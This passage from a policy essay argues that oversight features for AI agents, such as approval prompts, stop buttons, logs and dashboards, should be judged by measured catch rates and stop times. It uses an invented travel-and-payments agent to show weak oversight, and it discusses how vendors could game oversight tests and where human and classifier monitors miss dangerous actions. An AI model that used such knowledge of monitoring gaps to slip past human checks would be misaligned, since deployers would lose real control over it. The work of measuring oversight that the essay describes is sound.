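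Each result also needs a description of what the tester tested. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that an agent's performance belongs to a whole configured system, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U)

A published catch rate should name the model (M); the harness (H), which is the software around the model, including its permissions and screens; the environment (E) in which the agent acts, such as an airline's website; and the user or institution (U) that delegates the task. If the vendor changes the model but keeps the same prompts, the agent may make different mistakes, and people may catch fewer of them. Zhu and Cai also warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control", which is what a standard does if it requires only that the button be present.

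Measuring human oversight has some precedent. An ISO technical report on automated driving (ISO, 2018) includes measures of how well people take back control from the car.

### Where the pass marks come from

Some pass marks follow from the interface's purpose. A display meant to help people find errors must help them catch more than they would without it. When people are asked to approve an agent's actions, they must refuse dangerous ones more often than safe ones. A setting labelled "no calendar access" must block every way the agent could reach the calendar, because otherwise the label is false. Studies are needed to test whether a product meets these requirements, but not to justify them.

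Other pass marks follow from how much harm somebody is willing to accept. The earlier formula for how many dangerous actions get past an approval step can be rearranged to give the catch rate a deployer needs. If the agent attempts D dangerous actions a year, a share a of them produce a prompt, and the deployer can tolerate H getting through, the catch rate c has to be at least

c = (1 − H/D) / a

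If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the deployer can tolerate four getting through, people have to catch 60% of the ones they are prompted about when every action produces a prompt, and 80% when only three quarters do. If the deployer can tolerate only two and three quarters produce prompts, people would have to catch 107%. No redesign of the prompt can achieve that, so the deployer would have to make more actions produce prompts or prevent some of them.

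The same reasoning applies to a stop button. If the agent acts every i seconds, people take d seconds to press stop, and the deployer can tolerate N completed actions, the button has to work within N × i − d seconds. For example, if the agent acts every three seconds, the user takes 20 seconds to press stop, and the limit is ten actions, the button has to work within ten seconds. If the limit is five actions, even an instant stop is too slow, because the agent reaches the limit in 15 seconds, before the user presses the button.

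A bank has to choose how many wrong payments to accept, because research can't determine that number. A hospital should probably tolerate fewer errors than a travel agency. The evidence also doesn't support a single catch rate for every product, since people refused about 14% of bad actions in one study and 60% in another. How long to keep logs is also partly a choice, since some companies find errors much later than others.

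A standard-setter also has to decide who bears the risk that a test result is wrong by chance. Some good products will fail if the whole confidence interval has to lie above the pass mark, but some bad ones will pass if only the average has to. The stricter rule seems better for serious harms.

### One product under both kinds of rule

Valet is an invented agent that books travel and pays expenses for a large company. It has a polished dashboard, a stop button, a log and an approval prompt before every payment. Its users approve 97% of what it proposes, and the vendor cites this as evidence of active human review.

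An independent tester runs the standard. Reviewers catch 40% of planted errors with or without the dashboard, but those with it are more confident about the errors they miss. At the approval prompts, 60 employees each see one dangerous payment and nine refuse it, a catch rate of 15% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 26%). The employees also refuse 3% of safe payments. The log omits 2% of actions, all of them cancellations. Valet acts every three seconds. Users take 20 seconds to press the stop button, and Valet then takes 30 seconds to stop. The calendar setting works in every attempt, and results are the same on every plan.

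The company has chosen its pass marks in advance. The dashboard must raise the catch rate by at least 15 percentage points. People must refuse at least 60% of dangerous payments and at most 10% of safe ones. No more than ten actions may take effect before a stop. The log may omit at most 1% of actions and must include every kind of action.

| Part | Under a presence rule | What the tester found | Under the performance rule |
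|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Pass | 40% of errors caught with or without it | Fail |
| Approval prompts | Pass | 15% of dangerous payments refused, and 3% of safe ones | Fail |
| Stop button | Pass | 17 actions completed before the agent halts | Fail |
| Log | Pass | 2% of actions missing, all of them cancellations | Fail |
| Calendar setting | Pass | No access in any attempt | Pass |

Valet passes everything under presence rules, but under performance rules it passes only on its calendar setting and the consistency of its plans. If it attempted 100 harmful payments a year, 85 would go through. The 2% gap in the log would also be more serious than it sounds, because if Valet cancelled the wrong hotel room, the investigator would find the booking but no trace of the cancellation.

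By the definitions used here, the dashboard's failure shows that it is cosmetic. The approval prompt also fails because it is too weak for this company, but it is genuine, since it stops some payments that would otherwise go through.

The performance rule lets the vendor choose how to comply. Instead of building a faster stop button, the vendor could hold every payment and cancellation for 60 seconds, show users what is pending, and make the stop button clear the list. A user who noticed a bad payment on the list within 20 seconds and waited 30 more for Valet to halt would still prevent that payment and any that followed. The same 30-second stop would also be acceptable for an agent that acted once every ten minutes, because at most one action would take effect in that time. Both products would fail a rule that limited only the button's speed, say to ten seconds.

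### Different people get different results

The most obvious objection to a catch rate is that it depends on the reviewer and the task. An accountant may spot a false invoice that a salesperson would approve, so a single rate could be misleading for both.

American law has dealt with a similar problem for decades in medicine bottles, which have to be hard for children to open but easy for adults. Manufacturers test the bottles on people. In the standard test, at least 80% of children aged about three and a half to four must fail to open the package within ten minutes, even after a demonstration, and at least 90% of adults aged 50 to 70 must succeed. The results depend heavily on who takes part, so the rules specify the participants' ages, the time allowed and what the tester may show them. Regulators chose the 80% figure, and they can use it to reject bad bottles even though nothing in child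 development makes it the correct one.

For agents, the remedy is to publish results separately for each type of user. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing the final design of a medical device on at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Testing 15 people can reveal a confusing screen, but estimating a catch rate requires more. A vendor that sells to private travellers should have to test its product with them, as well as with professionals, who are easier to recruit.

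Testers can also compare each product with a plain reference screen that shows only the proposed action and two buttons. They would assign people at random to one or the other, so that differences between groups of people matter less. If accountants catch 70% of errors with the product and 65% with the plain screen, the product adds only five percentage points to what they catch with the plain screen.

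The objection is still partly right. A hospital won't learn much about its nurses from a test done with accountants, and a company with unusual work will have to run its own test.

### Gaming the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust during them. American regulators said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by testing cars on ordinary roads.

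An agent vendor could do something similar by showing clearer prompts in accounts that look like a tester's. More innocently, its engineers could learn which errors the test uses and highlight only those, as happened with the drug codes used to certify health records software. The people running the test can make this harder in several ways:

- They keep the test cases secret, draw new ones for each round and publish the old ones afterwards, so that outsiders can judge whether they were fair.
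- A regulator or a group of buyers assigns the tester and pays from a common fund, so the vendor can't pick a lenient one.
- The tester buys an ordinary account under an ordinary name, and runs some tests in real customers' accounts with payments disconnected.
- The vendor has to announce changes to the model, the screens, the permissions or the defaults, and the old result expires if it doesn't.

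Repeating every test after each update would be impractical, because vendors may update an agent every week and each round would require recruiting 60 people. Software can repeat the tests of settings, logs and stop times after each release. Tests with people could follow any change to a prompt or a default, with a full repeat every six months. Six months is a guess, and a standard-setter could shorten it if results changed quickly.

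The AI Act is one possible place for such a rule. Vendors of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for that monitoring by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The template could include a field for the latest catch rate.

Vendors will still game a secret test to some extent, because they will eventually learn which kinds of error testers tend to choose. Secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to criticise. Both problems seem smaller than those of a standard that a vendor can meet by submitting a screenshot.

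### Cost

Tests with people cost money, and a large vendor can spread the cost over more customers. But a better product needs fewer participants to pass. Suppose the pass mark is a 50% catch rate, each participant sees one dangerous action, and the whole confidence interval has to lie above 50%. A vendor whose true catch rate is 60% needs about 194 participants to have an 80% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 70% needs about 47. At €100 per participant, the tests would cost about €19,400 and €4,700 respectively.

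These are small sums for a company selling an agent to banks, but not for two people selling a travel app, particularly if they have to repeat the test for several kinds of user. A public body could pay for a shared set of test cases and recruit participants for several small vendors at once. Standard-setters could also require only automated tests for agents that can't spend money, delete anything or share data.

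Large vendors will keep some advantage. Presence rules also favor them, though, since a large company can employ people to write policies and fill in forms. A small vendor with an unusually good prompt might prefer a test, because it could show the result to customers who had never heard of it.

### When software reviews better than people

The hardest objection to answer is that people may be the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. Vendors would be right to complain about a standard that required a human at every step, because it could make products worse.

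For routine actions, this objection seems correct. A standard should therefore require the figure for the whole system as well as the one for people. The whole-system figure matters even without a classifier. If an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and its users catch half, 50 get through. If another attempts ten and its users catch only 20%, eight get through, so the second agent is safer despite its users' lower catch rate. Passi and Singh note that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent. Catch rates could therefore fall as agents improve, and that would not by itself mean that harm had risen.

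The most useful test of what people add would be to show them dangerous actions that the classifier missed, since those are the only ones where a second check can help. Anthropic's testers refused only about one in twenty of these actions.

Classifiers also need hidden and changing tests, probably more than people do, because their miss rates can depend heavily on which requests they are tested on. Software can't take over everything people do, because someone still has to decide which trips the agent may book, notice when a booking that broke no rule was the wrong one, and answer to the guest who lost a room. The tests of settings, stop buttons and logs therefore matter even if nobody approves individual actions.

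### Who could impose it

A government department or a large bank could immediately start refusing to consider agents without published results, and write the pass marks into the contract. It could also reserve the right to repeat the tests after an update and leave if the results got worse. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers demand access to the records of an incident and an independent review of it, and those terms would belong in the same contract. The vendor would risk losing the sale and later the renewal. This raises v, the profit from buyers who can tell real control from cosmetic control, in the earlier inequality for when real control pays.

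Small firms can't negotiate like this, but they would benefit if large buyers made the results public. Buyers would also have to do some checking of what vendors tell them. American federal agencies have to buy technology that disabled people can use, and vendors commonly report on their own products' compliance. If agencies accepted self-reported catch rates in the same way, they would be back to a presence requirement, which a vendor could meet by filing a report.

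Insurers could charge more to cover an agent that failed the test, or refuse to pay for losses from one that nobody had tested. The vendor would then lose customers who needed the insurance. Insurers would need enough claims to know which test results predict losses, and agents are probably too new to have produced them. An insurer could start by offering a discount for good results and adjust it as claims came in.

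Regulators can impose the largest penalties. Under the AI Act, they can fine a vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules for high-risk systems. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days of revenue. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which would usually hurt the vendor more. The July amendments give the Commission's AI Office a bigger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But regulators can't use these powers to enforce the oversight rules before December 2027, and the powers don't protect people who use agents for tasks such as booking a holiday. If the final standard requires only that vendors test for automation bias, regulators will also find it hard to punish a vendor that tested and did badly.

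Laws against deceptive advertising already cover nearly every product, including the travel agent, but a vendor can avoid making claims that anyone can check. "You're always in control" is vague enough to defend for years. Advertising a specific accuracy figure is much riskier. The software company Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, and the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general writing. Workado had to stop making such claims without evidence and tell its customers about the case. It didn't pay a fine, so the immediate loss was mostly to its reputation, although breaking the order could cost it money.

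Deception law would therefore work better alongside a purchasing rule. If a city government required Valet's vendor to publish its catch rate, the vendor could report the true 15% and probably lose business, or claim 60% and risk a deception case that a regulator could prove by repeating the test.
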